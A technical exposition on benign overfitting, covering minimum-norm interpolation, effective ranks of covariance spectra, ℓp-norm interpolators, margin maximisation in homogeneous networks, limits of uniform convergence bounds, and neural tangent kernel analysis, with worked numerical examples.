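The first row can count as benign only as part of a sequence in which n grows. One such sequence has a single direction of variance 1 and n² weak directions, each of variance n^(−3/2). At n = 100, it gives exactly the first row. As n increases, the added error from fitting noise tends to zero like 2/n, and r₀/n tends to zero like 1/√n.

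### Why many weak directions act like a penalty

The proof begins with the closed formula for the minimum-norm interpolator. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let ε be the list of noise values. Then θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and substituting y = Xθ∗ + ε gives

θ̂ = Pθ∗ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where P projects onto the space spanned by the training inputs. The first term is a distorted copy of the signal, which lacks any part of θ∗ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. The second term is the effect of the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the average excess risk is the sum of a signal error and a noise cost.

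Both depend on XXᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. This matrix is the sum of a strong part, from the first k directions, and a weak part, from the rest. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is the squared length of one input's weak coordinates, which is close to its expected value, Tₖ. The other entries are much smaller. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when rₖ ≥ bn, all n eigenvalues of the weak part lie within a constant factor of Tₖ, except with probability exponentially small in n. The weak part therefore behaves roughly like Tₖ times the identity matrix.

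Replacing it with exactly that matrix turns the formula for the strong coefficients into

θ̂_strong = X_strongᵀ(X_strong X_strongᵀ + Tₖ I)⁻¹y.

This is the solution of ridge regression, a classical method designed not to interpolate. Ridge regression minimises the squared training error plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameters, and here the penalty weight is Tₖ. The strong coefficients are therefore fitted as if they had been regularised, while the weak coefficients fit the remaining part of the labels. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this "self-induced regularization". It differs from implicit bias, which comes from the training method. Gradient descent selects the shortest interpolator, and the spectrum of the data then determines the strength of the penalty.

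In the worked example, the penalty is T₁ = 10, and the squared components of the 100 examples along the strong direction sum to about 100. Ridge regression therefore multiplies the coefficient by 100/(100 + 10) ≈ 0.91, which matches the table.

The noise cost follows from the same approximation. For a weak direction i, the noise contributes about (column i of X)·ε/Tₖ to the coefficient. That column has n entries of variance λᵢ, so the contribution has variance nλᵢσ²/Tₖ². An error in coefficient i counts λᵢ times in the excess risk. Adding up over the weak directions gives

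σ² n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)/Tₖ² = σ²n/Rₖ.

The strong directions add about σ²k/n, as in ordinary regression with k coefficients.

For the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues show that whenever rₖ is below bn, noise adds error of at least order σ²(k + 1)/n. No other boundary can therefore give substantially less error from noise than k∗ does. Since the upper and lower bounds match, the split into a predicting part and a noise-absorbing part is a property of the interpolator, not just a convenience of the proof.

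### Which spectra are benign

The conditions are very restrictive when the list of eigenvalues is fixed and infinite. For eigenvalues of the form λₖ = 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which means the eigenvalues must decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

The example λₖ = 1/k² shows why faster decay fails. The variance left after k directions is about 1/k, so rₖ is about k. Reaching rₖ ≥ bn then requires k∗ to be proportional to n, so k∗/n does not tend to zero. The same happens for every power above 1, and Mallinar and colleagues classify kernel regression with such eigenvalues as tempered. With λₖ = 1/(k log^β k), rₖ grows like k log k, so k∗ is of order n/log n and both parts of the error due to noise shrink like 1/log n. This overfitting is benign, but going from a thousand examples to a billion divides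 the error due to noise by only about three.

Finite dimension allows far more if it can grow with n. In the second example of Bartlett and colleagues, the eigenvalues of the original data fall exponentially. On their own they are hopeless for absorbing noise, because rₖ stays bounded however many directions are removed. Now add a little independent noise of variance ϵ to each of the d input coordinates. Overfitting becomes benign exactly when two conditions hold:

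- d grows faster than n.
- The total added variance ϵd is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

The upper limit on ϵd preserves the signal. The lower limit keeps the number of strong directions well below n. The original eigenvalues count as strong until they fall to about ϵd/n, which takes on the order of log(n/(ϵd)) directions, and this number would be comparable to n if ϵd were exponentially small in n. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard high but finite dimension as the typical case of benign overfitting, and the fixed infinite spectrum as an unusual one.

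### How easily a benign spectrum breaks

Since the conditions depend on thousands of tiny eigenvalues, small changes to the data can determine whether overfitting is benign. Imanov and colleagues start with one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n². Overfitting is benign for this spectrum because the extra test error from fitting noise tends to zero. They then raise n of the weak eigenvalues from 1/n² to 1/n. This changes a vanishing fraction of the directions and increases each of their variances by less than 1/n, but the extra error now tends to 0.171σ², so overfitting is tempered.

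The raised directions cause the error from noise because there are only n of them, as many as there are training examples, but they account for half of the weak variance. In the limit, the interpolator recovers a share of about 0.38 in each. The squared shares therefore sum to S ≈ 0.146n, and the error, σ²S/(n − S), is about 0.171σ².

Huge changes to a few directions do little harm. Imanov and colleagues prove that altering k directions, by any amount, changes S/n by at most 3k/n. In simulations with 200 examples and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, replacing k of the eigenvalues with values of up to a million raised S/n by only about k/n. The effect depends on how many eigenvalues move into or out of the region near κ, where the interpolator recovers an intermediate share.

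Imanov and colleagues also tested 3,000 random ReLU features of small images of handwritten digits, with 300 training examples. Although there were ten features per example, noise already added about 1.3σ² to the prediction error in simulation, because most of the features' variance lay in far fewer directions. Multiplying 300 weak directions by a thousand raised this to about 2.7σ², as the formula predicted. Multiplying the 20 strongest directions by a thousand instead raised it to about 3.4σ², but the formula gave 1.1σ² both before and after the change. They attribute this to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images, which eigenvalues do not describe and the 2020 theorem assumes is absent.

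### When the penalty is too strong

The original bound on the signal error is pessimistic. Alexander Tsigler and Bartlett later proved a sharper one, which *Deep learning* presents in two parts. The strong part of the signal contributes at most a constant times

(Tₖ/n)² (θ∗₁²/λ₁ + … + θ∗ₖ²/λₖ),

and the weak part contributes λₖ₊₁θ∗ₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂θ∗ₖ₊₂² + … . In the worked example, the 2020 bound is about 0.33θ∗₁² and the sharper one 0.01θ∗₁², both ignoring constants. The approximation used by Imanov and colleagues gives 0.008θ∗₁².

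The second part of the bound equals the signal's entire variance in the weak directions. The interpolator uses those directions to fit noise, so it learns almost nothing about any signal there. Favourable eigenvalues are therefore not enough if the labels depend on the weak directions. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, describe alignment between the signal and the strong directions as a basic requirement for benign overfitting.

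Interpolation can be the wrong goal even with perfect alignment and no label noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a problem with one strong direction of variance γ and d weak directions, each of variance 1. The label is the strong coordinate divided by √γ, so a perfect linear predictor exists. In the paper's simplified training set, every example has strong coordinate √γ and label 1. The weak parts of the examples are exactly perpendicular to each other, and each has squared length d. Real Gaussian inputs have these properties only approximately.

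Gradient descent from zero produces predictors that are combinations of the training inputs. One of these, the minimum-norm interpolator, recovers a fraction γn/(d + γn) of the true strong coefficient, the same shrinkage as ridge regression with penalty d. It predicts well only when n is much larger than d/γ, while the best combination of the training inputs already predicts well when n is much larger than d/γ². With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, these thresholds are 500 and 5 examples. The first is about r₀, which equals 501 here, so interpolation starts to predict well where the 2020 condition on r₀/n begins to hold.

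Their formulas also cover the cases in between, such as 50 examples. There, the interpolator recovers only 9% of the strong coefficient, and its test error is 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best combination has a test error of 0.09. It is the interpolator multiplied by 10, so it predicts 10 at every training input, where the label is 1, and its squared training error is 81.

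Predictions on the training inputs are a poor guide to predictions on new ones, because the predictor is built from the training inputs. When it is applied to one of them, that input's own weak part, which has a large squared length, inflates the prediction. A new input's weak part is nearly perpendicular to those of all the training inputs, so its prediction is not inflated. The same effect produces the harmless spikes in the worked example, where they fit noise. In this problem, the spikes make the strong coefficient look larger than it is, so a model that matches the training labels has to shrink it. Ranade and Sahai prove that between the two thresholds, any predictor that is a combination of training inputs and has a small test error must have a large training error. The best ridge penalty is negative because it has to cancel most of the penalty that the weak directions impose.

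Stochastic gradient descent can find such a solution, reaching a small test error throughout the range between the thresholds, if it uses each example once and takes large steps. The result depends on linearity. Linear predictors outside the span do no better on average if the strong direction is unknown, but Ranade and Sahai describe a nonlinear scheme that avoids the large training error.

### Other norms and other distributions

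Gradient descent finds the interpolator with the smallest ordinary length, but other training methods can find different ones. In some settings, Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, finds the interpolator whose largest coefficient in absolute value is smallest. Both quantities are cases of the ℓₚ norm, (|θ₁|ᵖ + … + |θ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p). Ordinary length is p = 2, and the largest absolute coefficient is the limit p = ∞. At p = 1 the norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and minimising it tends to give solutions with many zeros.

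Most earlier results for p ≠ 2 relied on Gaussian inputs, and so does the analysis of general norms by Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, removed that restriction for every p above 1. They assume independent coordinates with light tails, a signal confined to k strong directions, and N weak directions of equal variance s². Let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. Ignoring logarithms, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

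s²N^(2/q) k^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1).

The left inequality preserves the signal, and the right one limits the error that noise adds. For p = 2, the condition is s²N ≪ n ≪ N, which matches the 2020 theorem. In the worked example, the values are 10 ≪ 100 ≪ 10,000.

At p = 1.5, the same example gives roughly 0.5 ≪ 100 ≪ 460, which leaves more margin for the signal but much less for the noise. At p = ∞, the left side becomes 100,000, and the guarantee no longer applies. This does not show that the ℓ∞ interpolator fails, because for p other than 2, Barzilai and Shamir prove only that the condition is sufficient. But data that allow accurate prediction with gradient descent may not do so with an optimiser that reaches a different interpolator.

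Adamczak and colleagues obtain related conditions under weaker assumptions about the tails. For p = 2 they need the input coordinates to have slightly more than four finite moments, instead of the much lighter tails in the 2020 theorem. They also allow unequal weak variances. For p between 1 and 2, the effective number of weak directions becomes

(Σ λᵢ^(q/2))² / Σ λᵢ^q,

with both sums over the weak directions. At p = 2 this is Rₖ. Their theorem also caps n at a level that depends on p and the weak eigenvalues.

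A preference that suits the signal can increase the error caused by noise. Adamczak and colleagues recount a result for Gaussian inputs with equal variances, where only one true coefficient is nonzero. With d = n², the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ₁-norm interpolator shrinks only like σ²/log n, even though the ℓ₁ norm seems ideal for such a signal. Minimising an ℓₚ norm with p slightly above 1 brings the excess risk close to σ²/n. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm concentrates the noise in a few coefficients, while a slightly larger p spreads it more widely.

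Without Gaussian inputs, the ℓ₁ interpolator can fail altogether. Barzilai and Shamir construct a problem with one strong input coordinate, which is +1 or −1, and many weak ones, which are +s or −s. There are so many weak coordinates that every pattern of signs across the n examples very probably occurs. The smallest ℓ₁ norm needed to fit a set of residuals is then proportional to the largest residual. Minimizing the norm therefore sets the strong coefficient mainly to reduce the largest residual, and one extreme noise value can pull the coefficient far from its true value. For Gaussian inputs, the corresponding norm is nearly proportional to the square root of the sum of squared residuals, so the strong coefficient is close to the one least squares would give.

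For a suitable light-tailed noise distribution, the excess risk in this problem is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least one fifth, so it grows with more data. The construction requires the number of dimensions to be exponential in n, which no real data set satisfies. But Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and dimension give benign overfitting, so for the ℓ₁ norm the eigenvalues alone do not determine whether overfitting is benign.

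## Why the linear proof does not carry over to neural networks

The linear proof starts from a formula for the minimum-norm interpolator and counts the low-variance directions of a fixed covariance. A trained network has no such formula, and its features change as it learns. The usual alternative is to bound the test error of a whole class of models at once, but these bounds can fail when the models fit noise.

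### No formula for the trained network

With the logistic loss, the weights of a network that fits its labels never converge, because enlarging them always reduces the loss. But in many networks the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector, θ/‖θ‖, and a theorem describes the limit of this direction.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved most of the theorem, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, completed it. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and has four conditions:

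- The network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its trained weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H for some fixed H > 0. A two-layer ReLU network has H = 2 if both layers train. Adding thresholds (biases) or skip connections generally breaks this condition.
- The output varies with the weights without jumps or endless oscillation. All the usual layers qualify.
- The loss is logistic or exponential.
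- At some moment the network classifies every training example as labelled, with some room to spare. For the logistic loss, it is enough that L falls below (log 2)/n.

Under these conditions, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Solving this problem is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) for weights of length one. A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the constraints and has numbers cᵢ ≥ 0 such that

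θ = Σ cᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with cᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) > 1.

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. For a linear model, this gradient is the input xᵢ, so θ is a combination of training inputs, as in least squares.

Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights keep returning to is a KKT direction, but they did not show that the direction of the weights converges. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for functions that satisfy the second condition.

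Every KKT point of a linear model solves the minimisation problem, but for a network the KKT conditions are necessary and not sufficient, so a network can satisfy them without solving the problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1. If one neuron starts with a positive output weight and responds to both inputs, while the other responds to neither, training never moves the second neuron's weights, because small changes to them do not affect the loss.

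The first neuron must therefore fit both examples alone. Its weight vector turns towards (0, 1), the only direction the two inputs share. Both inputs have a small component in that direction, so the neuron needs large weights, and ‖θ‖² is 8 at the KKT point. If each neuron fitted one input, ‖θ‖² would be about 3.9. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the two values are 200 and 4. The KKT point is not even a local optimum, because using the idle neuron for a small part of the fit reduces ‖θ‖².

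If the initial weights point in random directions, this starting position has a probability of only about 0.6%. But Vardi and colleagues also construct a four-neuron network in which the KKT point is not a local optimum even though every neuron keeps nonzero weights. They also prove that fully connected networks without activations always reach a global optimum, and that a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches a local one if, at the KKT point, no neuron's weighted sum is zero on any training example.

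A proof of benign overfitting therefore cannot just analyse the maximum-margin network. It must either show that every KKT point predicts well, as some proofs for nearly orthogonal data do, or follow training step by step.

The theorem also describes a limit that real training approaches very slowly. The length of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/H) with training time t. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant step size, its margin was still increasing after 10,000 epochs. But they also prove that training passes through approximate KKT points after a finite time.

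For the squared loss, Vardi and Shamir (2020) prove in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no explicit function of the weights exactly characterises the implicit bias of gradient descent, even for a single ReLU neuron, although an approximate characterisation is possible in that case. In linear least squares, the corresponding function is the length of θ.

### Features that depend on the labels

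The 2020 theorem describes data by their covariance eigenvalues, which are fixed before training starts. For a network, the natural counterpart of the input x is the gradient ∇f(x; θ), since a small change in the weights changes the output by its inner product with this vector. In a two-layer network, the part of the gradient that belongs to neuron j is

aⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) x.

For a ReLU, φ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 otherwise. When training rotates wⱼ, the neuron becomes active on different inputs, so the features change.

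Lyu and Li show that the direction θ̄ in which training ends is the maximum-margin solution to a linear problem with features ∇f(x; θ̄). But we can't use this result to predict θ̄ before training, because the features themselves depend on θ̄.

The linear proof averages over the noise while holding the inputs fixed. This step fails for a trained network because its features depend on the noisy training labels. Even if we computed the features' eigenvalues at the end of training, we could not insert them into the linear proof's formula for the error caused by noise.

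A neural network's features can keep changing after it fits every label. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 neurons on simple synthetic data, and its predictions kept changing after it had classified every example correctly. Even at this width, the final predictions differed clearly from those of the same network with its pattern of active neurons frozen. Lazy training avoids this problem by keeping the weights so close to their starting values that the features barely change.

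### Training might not fit the noisy labels

In linear regression, interpolation is easy to prove. If the training inputs are linearly independent, some weights fit the labels exactly, and because the squared loss is convex, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to such weights. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues' construction shows that weights fitting any labels exist, but not that training finds them.

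Training may get stuck. In the example with two neurons, if neither neuron initially responds to either input, the output and gradient are zero on both examples, so the loss stays at log 2. Such a start is unlikely in a wide network, but a proof must still rule out every other way training could get stuck.

The KKT theorem doesn't help, since it assumes that the network already fits the labels. Ji and Telgarsky say their analysis covers the late phase of training, after some other argument has shown that the loss is small enough. That other argument is delicate when labels are noisy. A mislabelled photograph of a cat shares features with many correctly labelled cats, and training on each of them pushes the network's prediction for the mislabelled photograph away from its recorded label. The proof has to show that, for every mislabelled example, the effect of what is unique to it eventually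 outweighs the effect of the shared features.

### Bounds that cover a whole class of models

Uniform convergence is a standard way to bound test error without analysing the trained model directly. A uniform convergence bound is a number ε such that, for nearly every training set, the training error and test error of every model in a class differ by at most ε. If the class contains the trained model, that model's test error is at most its training error plus ε.

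The random-label experiments showed that uniform convergence bounds fail for the class of all functions a network can represent. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that these bounds can fail even for the smallest class containing the models that training actually produces on the data in question.

Their main example is a linear classifier without label noise. Each input has a signal part, which equals 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and a noise part with N Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/N. The classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives it the signal weights 2nu and makes its noise weights the sum of the training noise parts, each multiplied by its label. Its outputs, multiplied by the correct label, are then roughly as follows:

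| Input | From the signal | From the noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | near 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise part negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise contribution on a new example shrinks like √(n/N), so the classifier predicts well when N is much larger than n. But it misclassifies every example in the mirrored training set, where the noise part of each example has the opposite sign. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the mirrored set was as likely to occur as the original.

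A uniform bound may ignore a small share of training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every model. If that share is at most a quarter, some training set and its mirror image both remain. The classifier trained on the first has almost no test error but misclassifies every point in the second. So ε must be close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless even though every model in the class predicts well.

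Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

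They also evaluated two published bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least like n^0.68 because they contain weight norms, which increase with n. Larger batches made the bounds behave better.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the proof applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. The mirrored set makes a good classifier look bad. But as Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, a guarantee of good predictions only needs to exclude bad models that look good on their training data. They prove a different impossibility result that does concern such guarantees.

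Bartlett and Long study bounds on excess risk that depend only on the fitted model, the number of examples n and the desired confidence. They require each bound to hold for a broad set of distributions and not to get much worse when the amount of data grows by up to a factor of two. For every such bound, they construct distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most a constant times 1/√n, but for most n the bound stays above a fixed positive constant with probability at least one half.

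The argument compares two input distributions. The first is continuous, with one strong direction and about n² weak ones, so no training input ever recurs and overfitting is benign. The second draws from a finite list of inputs only a constant factor longer than the training set. A sizeable share of future inputs then match a training input exactly, and the interpolator outputs that input's noisy training label. If the input appears once in the training set, this adds σ² to the expected squared error at that input.

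Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not affect the interpolator. After this step, the training sets from the two situations are statistically the same, so they produce the same models. A valid bound must be large in the second situation, so it must also be large in the first, where the true excess risk is tiny. Any useful bound needs other information, such as knowledge of the input distribution.

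### Two defences of generalisation bounds

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a uniform bound can work if it covers only models that fit the training data exactly. This removes the difficulty with mirrored training sets, because a classifier that misclassifies the mirrored set does not fit it exactly, so the bound for that set does not cover the classifier.

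For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that every interpolator of length at most B has a test error of at most about

B²Tₖ/n,

where Tₖ is the total variance outside the k strongest directions. They then show that the shortest interpolator has length at most about ‖θ∗‖ + σ√(n/Tₖ). Substituting this for B gives

(σ + ‖θ∗‖√(Tₖ/n))².

This tends to the best achievable error, σ², when Tₖ/n tends to zero. The approximations hold if k/n and n/Rₖ also tend to zero, so the result recovers the benign overfitting of the 2020 theorem under slightly weaker conditions. The bound must be sharp down to its constant, because a bound twice as large would tend to 2σ² and could not distinguish benign from tempered overfitting.

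This does not contradict Bartlett and Long, whose result covers bounds that do not depend on the training error or the noise level. But the proof relies on Gaussian inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave other distributions as an open problem. Extending the proof to neural networks would also require an equally sharp bound for nonlinear models and an estimate of how large the weights must be to fit the noise.

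A broader defence comes from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, who argues that decades-old theory already accounts for benign overfitting. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

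If simple models receive more weight, a trained model has a good guarantee whenever it fits the data and compresses into a small file, even if other models in the class could fit pure noise. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to probability distributions over models, and researchers have used such methods to prove non-trivial guarantees for networks with billions of parameters.

Wilson also reproduces this behaviour in simple models. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the power of x, fits structured data sensibly but can fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a relative of the kernel machine, fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well.

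These examples support Wilson's claim that such behaviour is not peculiar to networks. But the bound above can show at most that an interpolating classifier beats guessing, so it cannot establish benign overfitting in the sense of vanishing excess risk. A classifier that reproduces every flipped label has to encode which labels were flipped. At η = 0.1, this takes about 0.47 bits (0.33 nats) per example, so log(1/P(h)) is typically at least 0.33n, whatever prior we choose in advance. The bound on the classifier's error therefore stays at about 40% or more, however large n becomes, while the best achievable error is 10%.

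### Why regression is harder than classification

The linear theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the input. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, shows what can happen without this assumption. The inputs have a few strong coordinates with almost any distribution and a weak part of very high dimension, whose values for different examples are nearly perpendicular. As n and d grow, with d growing sufficiently faster, the strong coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator approach the vector v that minimises

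E[(y − v·x_strong)² / ‖x_weak‖²].

The best linear predictor minimises the same average without the division. The weights appear because an interpolator satisfies θ·x = y on every training example, so it also satisfies that equation divided by ‖x_weak‖. The interpolator has zero training error on both the weighted and unweighted problems, but it solves the weighted one.

If the average label is linear in the strong coordinates, both problems have the same solution. Otherwise they can differ greatly, even when the covariance is a standard case for benign overfitting. In one of Shamir's examples with such a covariance, the strong coordinate x₁ is uniform between −a and a, the label is exp(x₁), and the squared length of the weak part is close to the label. For a = 1, the best linear predictor multiplies x₁ by about 1.10 and has a squared error of 1.41. The interpolator's coefficient tends to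 zero, so its error tends to 1.81, the same as always predicting zero.

The failure also requires the length of the weak part to vary with the strong coordinates or the label. If all weak parts have the same length, the weights cancel and the interpolator approaches the best linear predictor, even when the signal is nonlinear. Shamir's conclusion that one should not generally expect benign overfitting in misspecified regression therefore depends on this variation in length.

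A nonlinear output complicates the proof even when the model is correct. Consider a single neuron, f(x) = φ(θ·x), with labels y = φ(θ∗·x) + noise and a strictly increasing φ. To interpolate, the neuron must satisfy θ·x = φ⁻¹(y), which is linear regression on transformed labels. The noise averages to zero in the original labels but usually not after the transformation.

In one example, a leaky ReLU neuron has slope 0.1, one input coordinate is always 1, the weak parts have length one, and the true signal is zero. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, inverting the activation gives transformed labels of +1 and −10, with a mean of −4.5. The interpolating neuron learns this mean, so it predicts φ(−4.5) = −0.45 on new inputs instead of 0. Its excess risk stays near 0.2 no matter how much data it gets. Shamir proves that among these activations, only linear ones through the origin avoid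 such a bias for every zero-mean noise distribution.

Changing the loss in linear regression does not help either. Training with the absolute loss or the squared loss gives the same interpolator, but the best prediction is the median label under the absolute loss and the mean label under the squared loss. When skewed noise makes the median and mean differ, the interpolator cannot be optimal for both losses.

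Classification tolerates more error than regression because only the sign of the output counts. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) studied linear models with Gaussian features. They showed that with enough weak directions, the maximum-margin classifier is identical to the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels. They also found cases where this solution classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but its squared error is no better than that of always predicting zero.

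A variant of the worked example from linear regression shows how this happens. The strong coordinate equals the true label, 10 of the 100 training labels are flipped, and each of the 10,000 weak directions has a variance of 0.03. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of 300, so the strong coefficient is about 80/(100 + 300) = 0.2, whereas the best linear predictor of the noisy labels uses 0.8. The excess squared error is about 0.37, compared with 0.64 for always predicting zero. But the clean test error is only about 1%, because the spikes typically shift a new prediction by about 0.085, which is rarely enough to change its sign.

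If there are N weak directions, their variance must be well below n/N (0.01 here) for regression, but needs only to be well below √(n/N) (0.1 here) for classification.

Shamir extends the comparison to cases where the maximum-margin classifier and the minimum-norm interpolator differ. The strong part of the maximum-margin classifier approaches the minimiser of

E[max(0, 1 − y v·x_strong)² / ‖x_weak‖²].

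The same weights appear, but they now cause less error because a distorted v can still classify every input correctly. Suppose the strong coordinates separate the true classes with a gap, and each training label flips at random with probability η. Shamir proves that, under mild conditions, overfitting is benign for every η up to some positive level that depends on the distribution. If each class is also symmetric, in a suitable sense, around the line through the two class centres, overfitting is benign for every η below one half. These results need a very high dimension d, which must grow faster than n³ in Shamir's standard Gaussian example.

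Most positive results for trained networks concern classification, for two reasons. First, a proof only has to show that the signal outweighs the spikes on new inputs, not that the network recovers the signal's exact size. Second, the KKT theorem gives some information about where training ends with the logistic loss, but there is no comparable result for general nonlinear networks trained with the squared loss.

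## Very wide networks and stacks of linear layers

Two kinds of network depend nonlinearly on their parameters but are close enough to linear regression that its methods help analyze them. In a very wide network, the weights may barely move during training, so the network acts as a linear model in fixed features. A network without activation functions computes a linear function of its input, however many layers it has. Both kinds can overfit benignly when the input dimension grows with the amount of data. For a standard wide ReLU network in a fixed dimension, the theory predicts tempered overfitting in regression.

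### Replacing the network with its tangent

Let θ₀ be the initial weights. For weights θ close to θ₀, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, and its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which training does not change. The inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(z; θ₀).

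To see why width makes the expansion accurate, take a two-layer network with output weights fixed at +1 or −1 and the sum over its m neurons divided by √m. If every neuron shifts its value by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by √m·δ. A shift of about 1/√m per neuron is therefore enough to fit the labels. As m grows, each weight vector moves less, and a smaller share of the neurons switch on or off at any given input. For inputs of length one and Gaussian initial weights, the kernel approaches

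K(x, z) = x·z (1/2 − angle(x, z)/2π),

where the bracket is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs.

With the squared loss, gradient flow on the tangent model changes the list of training predictions F according to

dF/dt = −(2/n) K (F − y),

where K now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If this matrix is invertible and the network's initial output is zero, training ends at

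f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is an interpolating kernel machine like those Belkin and colleagues tested, with the NTK as its kernel. Among all weights that fit the labels in the tangent model, it uses those closest to θ₀. Lazy training therefore supplies both a formula for the interpolator and a guarantee that training reaches it.

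The same equation gives the time needed to fit the noise. The error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue ρ shrinks like exp(−2ρt/n). A simple signal lies mostly along a few eigenvectors with eigenvalues of order n, so the network learns it in a time that does not grow with n. Noise spreads evenly over all n eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues average 1/2 because K(x, x) = 1/2. After time t, noise therefore adds at least σ² exp(−2t/n) to the expected training error. Park, Bloebaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) prove in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* that fitting noise with a fixed kernel takes a time of order n.

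### Why the linear theorem does not settle the question

The tangent model is linear in its parameters, but its features lack the independent components that the 2020 theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires. A two-layer network has md tangent features, each an input coordinate that a neuron either passes on or sets to zero. All md features depend on the same d input numbers, so they cannot come from md independent components.

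Changing coordinates does not guarantee independent features. A kernel's eigenfunctions play the role of the perpendicular directions in linear regression and are uncorrelated with each other, but uncorrelated functions can still depend on each other completely. For inputs on a circle at angle t, two of the eigenfunctions are cos t and cos 2t, and cos t determines cos 2t because cos 2t = 2cos² t − 1.

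### What the eigenvalues predict

Mallinar and colleagues worked around this problem by treating the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables. This "universality" assumption leads to the same closed-form error formula that Imanov and colleagues used for linear regression. For kernels, the derivations of the formula come from statistical physics and are not rigorous. With no ridge penalty, the formula gives three cases:

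| Eigenvalues λᵢ | Limit of the test error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log^β i), with β > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i), or faster decay | Unbounded | Catastrophic |

The middle row follows from the formula, in which the test error due to noise is σ²n/(n − S), where S is again the sum of the squared shares λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). For large n, S and the sum of the shares, which equals n, become integrals. Integration by parts then gives S = (1 − 1/α)n, so the test error due to noise is ασ². The error in the signal vanishes, so the excess risk is ασ² − σ² = (α − 1)σ².

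For the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network with inputs on a d-dimensional sphere, α is (d + 1)/d, so the predicted excess risk is σ²/d, or 0.1σ² when d is 10. Here d is the dimension of the sphere's surface, so an ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space has d = 2. The excess shrinks as d grows, but for any fixed d, more data does not remove it.

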